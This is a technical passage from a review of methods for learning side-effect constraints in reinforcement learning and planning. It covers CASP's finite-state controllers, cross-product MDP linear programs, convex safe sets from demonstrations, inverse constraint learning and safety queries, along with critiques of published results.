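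These accuracies are probably too high. According to the thesis, the researchers chose the best of the ten controllers by accuracy on the test set and used the same results to choose the number of nodes. With 305 test trajectories, an accuracy of 91% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Picking the best of ten equally good controllers could therefore raise the reported accuracy by up to about 2.5 points on average. A third set of trajectories, used only for the final test, would have avoided this bias.

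The accuracies are also inconsistent with the F1 scores. If every trajectory has one true label and one predicted label, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the F1 scores, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. The F1 scores range from 83% to 86% for box-pushing with eight nodes, where the reported accuracy is 91.4%, and from 85% to 87% for driving with seven nodes, where it is 89.3%. The two measures may come from different runs or different ways of averaging. About 85% seems a safer estimate of accuracy for both chosen controllers, which is still good for so little training data.

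### What the predictor takes for granted

The designer has to supply features that reveal the harm. If "pedestrians nearby" were missing, a trip that soaked somebody could produce the same observations as a harmless one. Adding nodes to the controller would not help, because they add memory but no information about the surroundings. This is a serious limitation for side effects, which often occur because designers didn't realise that a feature mattered. Hyde and Santos (2024) address part of the problem for rewards that depend on history, with a method that learns the relevant triggers from data instead of relying on a given list of features.

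The labels also have to be correct. People may well disagree about how much splashing is too much. If they label nine trips "none" and one trip with identical observations "mild", the best-fitting controller predicts mild harm with probability 0.1 for all ten. Srivastava and colleagues leave noisy training data to future work. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) describes a later method that learns from approvals and rejections of whole trajectories, and its tests include inconsistent labels.

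Finally, the training trajectories come from an agent that mostly followed its original policy and sometimes took a random action. In the tests of history-dependent harm, that policy caused severe harm in about 95% of box-pushing runs and in every driving run. Harmless examples therefore come largely from the random actions, and they may look different from a deliberate detour. CASP's planner searches for routes that avoid harm, so it is likely to choose trajectories that are rare in the controller's training data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) instead uses trajectories recorded while an agent learns its task without constraints, which may give more variety because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

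## Adding the learned predictor to the linear program

The controller predicts harm from a whole trajectory, but a linear program over visit counts needs a cost for each state and action. CASP adds the controller's current node to the state, which makes the harm Markovian again, as a splash counter would.

### The cross-product MDP

Each state of the cross-product MDP is a pair (u,s) of a controller node and an original state. Srivastava and colleagues give its transition probabilities as

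P(u′,s′|u,s,a) = T(s,a,s′) · δ(u′|u,σ), where σ = L(s,a,s′).

The first factor is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. The labelling function L turns that step into a set of features σ. The second factor is the chance that σ moves the controller from u to u′. Suppose a fast move takes the car from a puddle to the next cell with probability 0.9, and the splash moves the controller from node 0 to node 1 with probability 0.8. The pair then changes from (0, puddle) to (1, next cell) with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

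The controller only keeps a record, so it doesn't affect how the car moves. Summing P over all nodes u′ gives T(s,a,s′), and the reward is still r(s,a). The best task value V* is therefore the same in both MDPs, so the planner can compute it in the smaller one. Every run begins at the controller's start node, so b0(u,s) equals b0(s) for that node and zero for all others.

Srivastava and colleagues took the construction from 1999 papers by Meuleau and colleagues on controllers for agents with incomplete information. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses a similar construction for a constraint that depends on the entire run. It adds a memory variable to the state and evaluates the constraint only at the end, which turns the problem into a constrained MDP.

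### The program, row by row

The unknowns are now y(u,s,a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s while the controller is at node u. CASP solves

maximise Σ_{u,s,a} r(s,a) y(u,s,a)

subject to these rows:

- **Flow:** Σ_a y(u′,s′,a) = b0(u′,s′) + γ Σ_{u,s,a} P(u′,s′|u,s,a) y(u,s,a) for every u′ and s′, with y(u,s,a) ≥ 0.
- **Harm:** y(c) = Σ_{u,s,a} y(u,s,a) Σ_{s′} P(u_⊥,s′|u,s,a) ω(c|u,σ,u_⊥) for every category c.
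- **Limits:** y(c) ≤ α_c for every category c.
- **Slack:** V* − Σ_{u,s,a} r(s,a) y(u,s,a) ≤ ζ.

This is the program for problem C with pairs in place of states, except for the harm row. In that row, the inner sum, written k_c(u,s,a), is the probability that the trip ends on this step and the controller outputs category c. The planner can compute it in advance from T, δ and ω, so it is a fixed cost for each pair and action, and the row is linear in y.

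Once the controller enters the terminal node u_⊥, it stays there, so without a further rule the program would count the same harm again at every later step. With γ = 0.99, a trip that ended after 28 steps would add about 75 to the total. Srivastava prevents this by making the controller output a blank whenever it was already at u_⊥, so only the first entry counts. For Markovian harm that the controller outputs at every step, the inner sum would have to cover all next nodes instead of just u_⊥.

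### Why the harm row is correct

Let E_{t+1} be the controller's output on the move from time t to time t+1. The claim is that, for every policy that reads the pair (u,s),

y(c) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(E_{t+1} = c).

The proof in Srivastava's thesis follows the visits to each pair:

1. The controller outputs a category only on entering u_⊥. If the agent takes action a in the pair (u,s), the probability of output c is k_c(u,s,a), whatever the time and whatever happened before.
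2. The probability of output c at time t+1 is therefore Σ_{u,s,a} Pr(u_t = u, s_t = s, a_t = a) k_c(u,s,a).
3. Multiply by γ^t, add up over all t, and swap the order of the sums. Each k_c(u,s,a) is then multiplied by Σ_t γ^t Pr(u_t = u, s_t = s, a_t = a).
4. That last sum is the definition of y(u,s,a), which gives the harm row.

The flow equations ensure that every solution y corresponds to some policy, so the program limits exactly the harm that the controller predicts for that policy, and any remaining error comes from the controller's predictions.

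The original problem multiplies the harm recorded at time t by γ^t, but the program multiplies it by γ^{t−1} because it discounts the move that leads to the harm. With γ = 0.99, this makes every positive limit about 1% stricter and leaves a limit of zero unchanged.

Recording history-dependent harm only at the end of a trip has a larger effect. Even if a car splashes somebody on its first move, the program discounts the harm as if it happened on arrival. If harm is certain, y(c) is 0.99²⁷ = 0.76 for a 28-step trip but 0.55 for a 60-step trip, so with a positive limit the planner can make a harmful trip count for less by arriving later. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) avoids this by limiting the undiscounted share of trajectories in each category.

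### A street with three puddles

An example shows what the extra memory does. A car drives through three cells in a row. Each cell has a puddle with probability 0.5, which the car detects only on arrival. Driving through a cell has a cost of 1 if the car goes fast and 2 if it goes slowly, and γ is 0.9. A trip counts as mildly harmful if the car splashes at least twice.

The controller has nodes for 0, 1 and "2 or more" splashes, plus the terminal node. It starts at 0, and each splash moves it up by one. When the car leaves the third cell, the controller outputs "mild" if the count, including any splash in that cell, is at least two. Writing "2+" for "2 or more", the harm row is

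y(mild) = y(1, 3 wet, fast) + y(2+, 3 wet, fast) + y(2+, 3 wet, slow) + y(2+, 3 dry, fast) + y(2+, 3 dry, slow).

The first term covers trips where the second splash happens in the last cell. The other four cover trips that already had two splashes, which count as mild no matter how the car drives at the end.

The flow equations carry the count from cell to cell. For instance, the car can arrive at a puddle in cell 3 with one splash behind it either by splashing for the first time in cell 2 or by bringing one splash from cell 1 and not adding another:

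y(1, 3 wet, fast) + y(1, 3 wet, slow) = 0.45 [y(0, 2 wet, fast) + y(1, 2 wet, slow) + y(1, 2 dry, fast) + y(1, 2 dry, slow)].

The factor 0.45 is the discount of 0.9 times the 0.5 chance of a puddle.

| Plan | Expected cost | Trips with two or more splashes |
|---|---|---|
| Slow through every puddle | 4.07 | 0% |
| Limit of 0, policy reads only the cell and puddle | 3.57 | 0% |
| Limit of 0, policy also reads the node | 3.24 | 0% |
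| Limit of 0.081, policy also reads the node | 3.11 | 10% |
| No limit | 2.71 | 50% |

With a limit of zero, the best plan is to drive fast through the first puddle, wherever it is, and slowly through any others. A policy that depends only on the current cell can't do this, because its action at a puddle in cell 3 can't depend on earlier splashes. To rule out a second splash, it can drive fast through puddles in only one of the three cells, and the best choice is the first cell.

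*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* found a similar difference in experiments with neural networks. A policy that received only the current state could not fully satisfy a history-dependent constraint, so the paper's method also gives the policy a learned summary of the history.

The planner extracts the policy as before, by dividing visit counts:

π(a|u,s) = y(u,s,a) / Σ_{a′} y(u,s,a′).

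With a limit of 0.081, which allows two or more splashes on a tenth of trips, the solution for a puddle in cell 2 after a splash in cell 1 has 0.09 fast passes and 0.135 slow ones. The car therefore drives fast there with probability 0.09/0.225 = 0.4. If it does, the trip will count as mild whatever happens next. A third splash adds no further penalty, so the car also drives fast through any puddle in cell 3. A designer who objects to the third splash needs a separate category for trips with three splashes.

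To follow such a policy, the agent has to run the controller as it acts. After every step, it computes the features, updates the node and looks up the next action. If the learned moves between nodes are probabilistic, it has to sample the next node from the probabilities in δ.

### The price of memory

A controller with N nodes multiplies the number of variables and the number of flow equations by N. Each of the K categories of harm adds a harm row and a limit, and the slack adds one more row. In the three-puddle street, the three counting nodes raise the number of variables from 12 to 36. Twelve of the 36 belong to impossible pairs, such as two splashes before the car has left the first cell, so the planner can drop them.

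If the map fixes where the puddles and pedestrians are, the driving task on a 15 by 15 grid has 225 × 2 = 450 combinations of position and speed, with eight moves in each.

| Memory | Variables | Flow equations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | 450 |
| Controller with seven nodes | 25,200 | 3,150 |
| Exact running total for the "quarter of the route" rule | 406,800 | 50,850 |

The last row assumes 28-step routes, where the total can take up to 113 values. The learned controller needs much less computation because it only approximates the rule.

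Seven nodes make the problem seven times as large, which is manageable on this grid but matters more in larger problems. An MDP with 10,000 states grows to 80,000 with eight nodes. On a racetrack of about that size, Miura and colleagues took 6 to 15 minutes to solve their sequence of full linear programs. Using a separate controller for each harm would multiply the node counts, so two controllers with seven nodes each would make the problem 49 times as large. CASP avoids this by using one controller for all categories.

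Srivastava and colleagues solved their programs with APOPT, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear problems, on a machine with 80 GB of memory. They report how long the controllers took to train, but not how long planning took.

### Trips that never end

The controller outputs a category only at the end of a trip, so a trip that never ends has no recorded harm. This can produce strange plans when the harm limit is zero. Suppose the robot slips and drags an unwrapped box over the rug. The controller will record harm if the robot delivers the box, so the plan can stay within its limit only if the robot never delivers it.

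The objective penalizes this, since wandering forever at a cost of 1 per step adds up to 100. The slack also limits how often this can happen. If the job normally costs 28 and the slack is 20%, the plan may cost 5.6 more on average. An endless run costs 72 more than a normal one, so at most about 8% of runs could be endless. Srivastava and colleagues do not report how many of their runs finished, so it is unclear whether this was a problem in practice.

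One remedy is to add a linear constraint that requires a minimum expected discounted number of completed trips, which is the sum of y(c) over all categories, including "no harm". Another is to record a harm as soon as it is certain. This works when the harm depends on a count of splashes, but not when it depends on the share of the route that is wet, because later dry cells can lower that share.

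### Results on the 15 by 15 grids

Srivastava and colleagues tested CASP on box-pushing and driving with γ = 0.99 and harm limits of zero. They set the slack to 15%, 20% and 25% of the optimal task cost and simulated each policy 10,000 times. They used controllers with four nodes for Markovian harm, and with eight nodes in box-pushing and seven in driving for history-dependent harm.

They compared CASP with the original policy, which ignores harm, and with two versions of the LMDP planner, one with a perfect model of harm and one that learned its model from approvals. The table shows the percentage of runs with any harm, with ranges covering all three slack values.

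| Test | Original policy | LMDP, perfect model | LMDP, learned model | CASP, 15% slack | CASP, 20% and 25% slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing, Markovian | 97% | 97% | 97% | no solution | 0% |
| Driving, Markovian | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Box-pushing, history-dependent | 97% | 97–98% | 97–98% | no solution | 0% |
| Driving, history-dependent | 100% | 99% | 94–99% | 0% | 0% |

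Wherever CASP found a plan, it removed almost all the harm. If none of 10,000 runs causes harm, the true rate is very probably below 0.03%. The 0.05% for driving means that five of the 10,000 runs caused harm. A plan with a limit of zero has no predicted harm, so these five probably came from small errors in the four-node controller or in the solver's arithmetic.

Most of the harm in the history-dependent tests was severe. In the published results, however, the LMDP planner with a perfect model and 15% slack appears to cause mild harm in 95% of box-pushing runs and severe harm in 2%. At 20% and 25% slack, the harm is mostly severe, as it is for the original policy. The two numbers at 15% may have been swapped.

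### What the three slacks show

The slack in problem C determines whether a solution exists, but not which plan is best. The box-pushing results therefore imply that the lowest-cost plan without predicted harm has a cost between 15% and 20% higher than the original plan's. That plan exceeds the cost limit at 15% slack, and the program returns it at both 20% and 25%. In driving, the lowest-cost plan without predicted harm has a cost at most 15% higher than the original's, so the program returns the same plan at all three slacks.

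The box-pushing range would fit a robot that wraps the box once. Wrapping costs 5, which is 15% to 20% of a task cost between 25 and 33. A job of about 28 moves costs roughly that much once picking up the box, slips and discounting are included. The published tables don't list task costs, so the reader can only work out a range. Solving the program once without the slack row and reporting the cost would have given the exact loss.

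CASP's "no solution" result also misses a useful compromise. Suppose the robot chooses at random before each job, following the clean plan with probability 0.75 and the original plan otherwise. The clean plan costs at most 20% more, so the mixture costs at most 15% more on average, which is within the slack that CASP found too small. The mixture would cause harm in about 24% of runs instead of 97%. Solving Problem B, which minimises harm within a given slack, would find this plan or a better one.

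### How much the tests depend on memory

Limits of zero make the history-dependent tests less demanding than they look. In box-pushing, harm is mild once the robot has dirtied 1% of the rug. If the rug covers 100 cells or fewer, a single dirty cell reaches that threshold, so a plan with no mild or severe harm must keep the rug entirely clean, which is also what the Markovian test requires.

In driving, a car may go fast through puddles on up to a quarter of its route if no pedestrians are nearby. Memory could help it use this allowance, as in the three-puddle street. But a car that slows down for every puddle also causes no harm, and it needs no memory. We would need the task costs to tell whether CASP's plan was better than this simple rule.

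Positive limits are a better test of memory, because the planner then has to decide which trips may become harmful. Srivastava's thesis includes such tests with a slack of 15% and limits of 0.1 or more for both mild and severe harm. Eight nodes worked best for box-pushing and seven for driving. With five nodes, the driving program had no solution for the two stricter pairs of limits, so the thesis shows the original policy's harm instead.

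Srivastava and colleagues report that the eight-node and seven-node controllers avoided all harm in these tests. This is surprising because the program maximises task reward, so it should use any harm allowance that increases reward. The original policies cause harm in nearly every run, so with limits of 0.1 the best plan should reach at least one limit and cause harm in about a tenth of runs or more. The box-pushing result also conflicts with the program's failure to find a harmless plan within a slack of 15% when the limits were zero.

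False alarms could explain both results. If the controller predicts some harm on a harmless route, the program excludes that route when the limit is zero and allows it when the limit is 0.1. The solver may also have stopped before reaching the best plan. In either case, the tests showed no harm, but the limits themselves did not require that.

### What the comparison can establish

The gap between CASP and the LMDP planner is large, but the two differ in three ways. CASP applies the slack to the whole task, whereas the LMDP planner gives each state a share. CASP's policy depends on the controller node, while the LMDP policy depends only on the original state. Finally, CASP maximises reward under a limit on harm, whereas the LMDP planner minimises harm within the slack.

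The slack shares alone can explain the driving results. Going fast costs 1 per step, so the optimal discounted cost is at most 1/(1 − γ). With a slack of 25% of that cost, the share for each action, (1 − γ)ζ, is at most 0.25. Slowing down for a puddle costs 1 more than driving through it fast, so the LMDP planner could not slow down even once, however good its model of harm was. It could avoid harm only by taking a clean route almost as short as the original, and these maps apparently had none.

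The same bound makes the LMDP planner's earlier successes harder to interpret. Saisubramanian and colleagues greatly reduced harm on driving grids of the same size, with the same costs for fast and slow moves and γ = 0.95. Their slacks were typically within 15% of the task cost, which limits each action's share to 0.15. Either those maps had clean routes that were nearly as short, or their program applied the slack less strictly than the formula. The LMDP planner's complete failure in the CASP experiments may therefore be partly due to the choice of maps.

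In box-pushing, none of the six state variables that Srivastava and colleagues list records whether the robot has wrapped the box. If the experiments used exactly these variables, the LMDP planner could not distinguish pushing a wrapped box from pushing an unwrapped one, so it would gain nothing by wrapping the box, even with unlimited slack. CASP's controller could still keep track of the wrapping. The harm that the researchers classify as Markovian would then depend on the history.

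The most informative missing baseline is Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein's sequence of constrained problems, which applies the slack to the whole task. Srivastava and colleagues cite the paper's criticism of slack shares but did not test its method. On Markovian harm, with a correct harm model and a state that records wrapping, the method should match CASP's zero harm at 20% and 25% slack. At 15%, it would return a plan with some harm, whereas CASP returns no plan.

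Running the same method on the cross-product MDP would then isolate the effect of memory, and running the LMDP planner on that MDP would isolate the effect of the slack shares. Both comparisons could reuse the controllers that Srivastava and colleagues already trained.

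## Other ways to learn and use a constraint

CASP enlarges the state because the harm can depend on the history. When the current state and action determine the harm, the planner can keep the original states. It evaluates the learned cost ĉ(s,a) for every state and action, then adds one row to the program over visit counts:

Σ_{s,a} ĉ(s,a) y(s,a) ≤ d.

The cost can come from a random forest or a deep neural network, and the program stays linear because the predicted costs enter it as constants. Saisubramanian and colleagues gave their learned penalties to the LMDP planner, which divides the slack among the states. The same penalties could be used in this program's cost constraint, where a single slack could apply to the whole task.

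The unit of the constraint row depends on what the model predicts. If the model predicts a penalty of 5 for a mild splash and 10 for a severe one, then without discounting, a limit of 10 allows one severe splash or two mild ones. To limit them separately, a designer can train the model to predict the probability of each category and give each category its own row.

People may also find it hard to specify the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns both the cost function and the limit from preferences. The learned cost and limit need not match the true numbers as long as they allow the same policies. For the delivery robot, a cost of 10 per repair with a limit of 18 is the same constraint as a cost of 1 per repair with a limit of 1.8.

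### Safe demonstrations with unknown goals

Drivers at a crossroads turn in different directions and prefer different speeds, but they all keep their distance from other cars. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations from such drivers to find safe policies without learning what each driver wanted.

Each state and action has a list of features f(s,a), such as speed and distance. A policy's feature totals are their expected discounted sums, F(π) = Σ_{s,a} f(s,a) y(s,a). Lindner and colleagues assume that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights φ, so V_c(π) = φ·F(π). They take the feature totals of k safe demonstrators and accept any policy whose totals are a weighted average of them:

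F(π) = Σ_i λ_i F(π_i), with λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i λ_i = 1.

Every such policy is safe, because

V_c(π) = Σ_i λ_i φ·F(π_i) = Σ_i λ_i V_c(π_i) ≤ Σ_i λ_i d = d.

This holds for any φ and d and any number of constraints. The demonstrators only have to be safe, so they can be bad at their own tasks.

The proof fails if the cost is not linear in the features. Suppose the features are "fast" and "near pedestrians". One driver always goes fast on empty roads, and another always goes slowly near pedestrians. A car that spends half its time driving fast near pedestrians and half driving slowly on empty roads has feature totals equal to the average of the two drivers' totals. Adding a third feature, "fast near pedestrians", would exclude this car. In a finite MDP, the planner can use the visit counts as features, since every cost c(s,a) is linear in them.

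The safe set can be added directly to the linear program, with the weights λ_i as extra variables and the equations above as extra rows. Lindner and colleagues instead compute the flat faces of the set and turn each one into a cost function with a limit, so that any CMDP solver can use them. To keep the number of faces down, they add demonstrations one at a time, always choosing the one furthest from the current set, and stop when the rest are close enough to it.

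### Why the safe set can be too small

Suppose the true limit on the delivery robot's repairs is 1.8, but the demonstrators' robots average 0.5 and 1.5 repairs. The set then contains only policies that average between 0.5 and 1.5 repairs. The best of them earns 64.3 instead of 65.2.

The set's lower limit on repairs has a stranger effect. If the pay for a fast job fell from 10 to 5, the robot would do best to work carefully all the time and earn 60. The set excludes this policy because no demonstrator had so few repairs, so the robot has to accept half a repair and earns 55.9. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions, since some unknown cost might penalise having too few repairs. A designer who knows that no feature ever reduces harm can remove the lower limit by requiring feature totals to be no higher than the average, instead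 of equal to it.

The set grows as the demonstrations become more varied. Suppose the demonstrators act optimally, their rewards are linear in the features, and new tasks come from the same distribution as theirs. If the true safe set has at most 10 corners, the paper's bound guarantees that after 459 demonstrations, a new task has at most a 10% chance of losing any reward. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features. The planner also has to estimate the feature totals from sample runs, so safety is guaranteed only to within a small margin and with high probability. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

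Lindner and colleagues prove that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that explains the demonstrations and then maximises it, can be unsafe. If a demonstrator mixes fast and careful work, always working fast is just as good under any reward that explains the mixture, as it was under the fixed price per repair.

They also prove that a single shared penalty may not explain demonstrations of several tasks. Similarly, the robot's critical penalty changed with the reward for a fast job.

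In tests on 10 by 10 grids, the safe set always gave safe policies, and their rewards approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the inverse reinforcement learning methods was safe. In simulated driving, Lindner and colleagues learned the set from demonstrations of left and right turns, then tested the car on going straight. The car stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it earned a high reward. When the set was small, the solver sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car waited before the crossroads.

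On the grids, copying the best demonstrated policy worked as well as using the safe set until the transition probabilities changed. The copied policy then became unsafe, but the safe set remained valid because it limits feature totals, whatever actions produce them. This is a reason to prefer a few meaningful features to raw visit counts, which may be impossible to reproduce under new transition probabilities.

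### Inferring what the demonstrators avoided

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually assumes that the reward is known and infers the cost or the forbidden actions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a procedure that alternates between planning and inference:

1. Find the best policy under the constraints inferred so far.
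2. If it takes a route that the demonstrators avoided, add a constraint that rules out that route.
3. Repeat until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) used similar reasoning in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They sampled trajectories that had a lower cost than the demonstrated ones and treated the sampled trajectories as unsafe. They then used an integer program to find a set of unsafe states consistent with all the trajectories.

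Many constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated always explains them, but it leaves the agent little to do. A common remedy is to look for the smallest set of forbidden states and actions that explains the detours. This is much less cautious than the convex safe set. If a hole in the floor is far from any useful route, nobody detours to avoid it, so the smallest set doesn't include it.

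The demonstrations also cannot show whether people regard a state as forbidden or merely undesirable. Liu and colleagues give an example where the shortest path earns 10 and passes through a certain state, but the demonstrators take another path that earns 9. Either a ban on the state or a penalty of 1.5 would explain this choice. If the second path earns only 8 in a new task, an agent that learned the ban still takes it, but an agent that learned the penalty takes the shortest path, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty. Liu and colleagues present this as a reason to learn constraints if they are meant to carry over to new tasks. Learning a constraint is an advantage only if people would accept any loss to avoid that state.

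If the forbidden state-action pairs are known, we can add the constraint y(s,a) = 0 for each one and solve the linear program for the exact optimum. Inferring the pairs is harder because each new constraint changes the policy used in the next comparison.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) makes the comparison with a classifier that separates the learner's states from the expert's as sharply as possible. A classifier that can take any form marks the states that the learner visits more often than the expert. The learner's cost then cannot exceed the expert's, so the demonstrations also supply the limit. For a fixed classifier and a finite set of states, this constraint is again a single row of the linear program.

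Many of these methods need either exploration by the agent or recordings of unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. They fit a model of the robot's movements to the demonstrations, then vary the expert's actions for a few steps inside that model. If a variation would earn more than the expert did, counting the estimated reward after those steps, they train a neural network to mark it as unsafe, because an optimal expert would have used it if it had been allowed.

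On five simulated robot tasks, they trained the constraint on 50,000 steps of expert behaviour. The main comparison method also had 200,000 steps from policies that might break the constraint. The new method still reduced violations by 35% to 97%. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps, and the reward rose by 8%. In some other tasks, the extra safety lowered the reward.

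A single demonstration can be enough to estimate a constraint when the designer knows its form and is missing only one number. Zhang, Chou and Chiu estimated a position limit of −3.0 as −2.98 for one robot, but as −2.05 for another whose demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well.

The method needs a known reward, a model that stays accurate slightly away from the demonstrations, and a very good expert. If the expert overlooks a harmless shortcut, the network learns that the shortcut is forbidden, whereas the convex set would leave it out only until someone demonstrated it.

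### Asking which changes are acceptable

A robot can also ask the user which features of its surroundings it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide these features into free, locked and unknown. The robot may change free features, such as its own position, but must never change locked ones, such as an expensive vase. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. The planner adds the row y(s,a) = 0 for every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

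Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the planner first works out which ones matter:

1. Treat all the unknown features as free, find the best plan and note which of them it changes.
2. Lock different combinations of the noted features, solve again for each, and note any new features that the plans change.
3. Stop when all combinations of the noted features have been covered.

In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest plan dirties a carpet. If the carpet is locked, the robot moves a box and opens a door. If that box is locked too, it moves a second box instead, and if both boxes are locked, it walks round them and opens the same door. The robot therefore only needs to know about the carpet, the two boxes and the door, not about a third box or two other doors. The four relevant features have 16 combinations, but 11 of them cannot lead to a new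 plan, so the algorithm skips them.

The 2018 method is for a robot that already has a safe plan and may ask one question, about at most k features, to find a better one. Suppose it can ask about one rug, and crossing rug A would save 3 moves while crossing rug B would save 5. If it asks about A, the worst case is that only B is free, and it misses a saving of 5 moves. The robot asks about B instead, because its worst-case regret is then only 3 moves, which happens if only A is free.

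Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a 6 by 6 grid with 10 carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and took less time. A greedy method did almost as well when k was small but fell behind as k grew. When k approached the number of carpets, even random questions were good.

When the robot starts with no safe plan, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, let it ask about one feature at a time until it finds one or proves that none exists. Standing still would be safe, so they add a row to the linear program that requires a minimum expected number of visits to the goal.

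Suppose one route requires opening a door and crossing a carpet, and the other requires opening the same door and moving a box. The user allows the door with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each. Asking about the carpet first, because it is more likely to be allowed than the door, takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first takes only 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes.

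Finding the exact best order of questions becomes slow, so the paper uses two lists. One contains the features that each route would change. The other contains the smallest sets of features that would block every route if locked. In this example, those sets are the door alone, and the carpet and box together. A safe plan exists if every blocking set contains a free feature, and no safe plan exists if every route would change a locked feature. The simpler of the paper's two rules is to ask about the feature expected to settle the largest share of the two lists. The door scores 0.75, and the carpet and box each score 0.5.

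On 6 by 6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules needed almost as few questions as the best possible order. With 14 carpets, computing that order took 41 seconds per question, far longer than either rule took.

These methods need no training data, and the user answers questions in ordinary terms. But a robot can only ask about features that its state contains, so it will never ask about the rug if its designers forgot to represent it. Each two-valued feature can also double the number of states, although locking a feature removes the states in which it has changed.

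### A neural classifier of whole trajectories

In contrast to CASP, Low and colleagues replace the small controller with a recurrent neural network, which processes a trajectory step by step and predicts its category of harm. The network's memory is a list of real numbers rather than one of seven nodes, so pairing it with the state does not give a finite cross-product MDP. In principle, the share of harmful trips is linear in the probabilities of whole trajectories, but eight moves and 28 steps give about 2 × 10²⁵ possible action sequences, too many for any solver to list.

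They use a multiplier method instead, which requires knowing how a change in the policy affects the predicted harm. One option is to run the policy, score each trajectory and make all the actions in harmful trajectories less likely. This also discourages the harmless actions in those trajectories. For example, a robot that does harm only while pushing a box should not have to change how it walks to the box.

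Low and colleagues use the transition model to find which actions most affect the predicted harm. They fix the random draws behind each simulated run, so that its states and actions become smooth functions of the policy's parameters. For discrete choices, they use a smooth approximation. They can then differentiate the classifier's output through the whole trajectory to measure each action's effect. The derivative is almost zero when the classifier is nearly certain, so they regularise the classifier and start with a positive multiplier.

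The table shows average results on the grids, with a harm penalty of 5 for mild and 10 for severe harm.

| Method | Box-pushing: reward | Harm penalty | Driving: reward | Harm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDP planner | −30.43 | 0.76 | −26.59 | 8.24 |
| Multipliers, scores only | −28.29 | 59.00 | −28.10 | 5.10 |
| Multipliers, differentiating the classifier | −26.80 | 0.30 | −25.78 | 2.97 |

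Differentiating the classifier gave the best averages throughout, and in box-pushing it did much better than using scores alone. Its advantage over the LMDP planner in driving is less certain because the penalties varied so much (standard deviations of 6.6 for the new method and 8.8 for the LMDP planner).

These grid tests don't show what a trajectory classifier adds, because Low and colleagues used a classifier that labels one state-action pair at a time to match the LMDP planner's setting. A linear program with learned cost rows could have handled that kind of harm exactly, and its solution would have shown how close the multiplier method came to the optimum.

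They tested the trajectory classifier on two tasks with continuous states, and required at least 95% of trajectories to be free of harm. In one, an agent had to reach a goal beyond a dirty zone, where staying for more than one step caused harm. In the other, a heating system had to keep a server room from staying above 21°C for two or more steps in a row. The classifiers reached about 99% accuracy after training on close to 200,000 labelled trajectories for each task, whereas CASP's controllers used 75 and 300. At ten seconds per label, a person would need more than 550 hours to label 200,000 trajectories, so this approach is only realistic when a rule or a sensor can do the labelling.

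In the navigation task, the new method almost always met the 95% target, while an agent trained only on reward caused harm in nearly every run. In the heating task, most training runs ended with a safe policy. Training with scores alone never met the navigation target and did not converge in any heating run.

The harm rules need little memory. A five-node controller could count the steps in the dirty zone, and seven nodes would be enough for the server room. The linear program can't be applied directly here because the state is continuous, and the planner would first have to divide it into cells. The neural classifier also works without a designer's list of true-or-false features, which may partly explain why it needs so much data.

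### What each method needs

An "exact optimum" in the table means the best policy under the learned constraint for a finite MDP with known transition probabilities. Solving the linear program requires those probabilities, but building the convex set does not. A controller with seven nodes is small enough to draw, but learned nodes are unlabeled, so an engineer still has to work out what information each one stores.

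| Method | What people provide | Model and state size | Can people read the constraint? | Exact optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cost row | Feedback on single actions, or preferences | Known model, original states | Yes, as a cost for each action | Yes |
| Convex safe set | Varied safe demonstrations and features | Known model, original states | Partly, as limits on combinations of features | Yes, within the set |
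| Inverse constraint learning | Near-optimal demonstrations and the reward | Often a simulator or learned model; continuous states possible | Yes for a list of forbidden states, hardly for a neural network | Only for planning with a finite list or cost table |
| Safety queries | A few answers about features | Known model; states multiply with the features | Yes | Yes |
| CASP | 75 to 300 labelled trajectories and features | Known model; states times controller nodes | Partly | Yes |
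| Neural trajectory classifier | Close to 200,000 labelled trajectories in the continuous tasks | Known model; continuous states possible | Hardly | No, a local optimum |

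## What errors in the learned constraint do to the plan

The linear program returns the best plan for the model it is given. If that model underestimates a harm, or how often the robot breaks down, the plan can meet every limit in the model and still exceed one in use.

### A bound that is usually too loose

Suppose the predicted cost ĉ(s,a) is never more than ε away from the true cost c(s,a). For any policy, the true and predicted totals differ by

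V_c(π) − V_ĉ(π) = Σ_{s,a} [c(s,a) − ĉ(s,a)] y(s,a).

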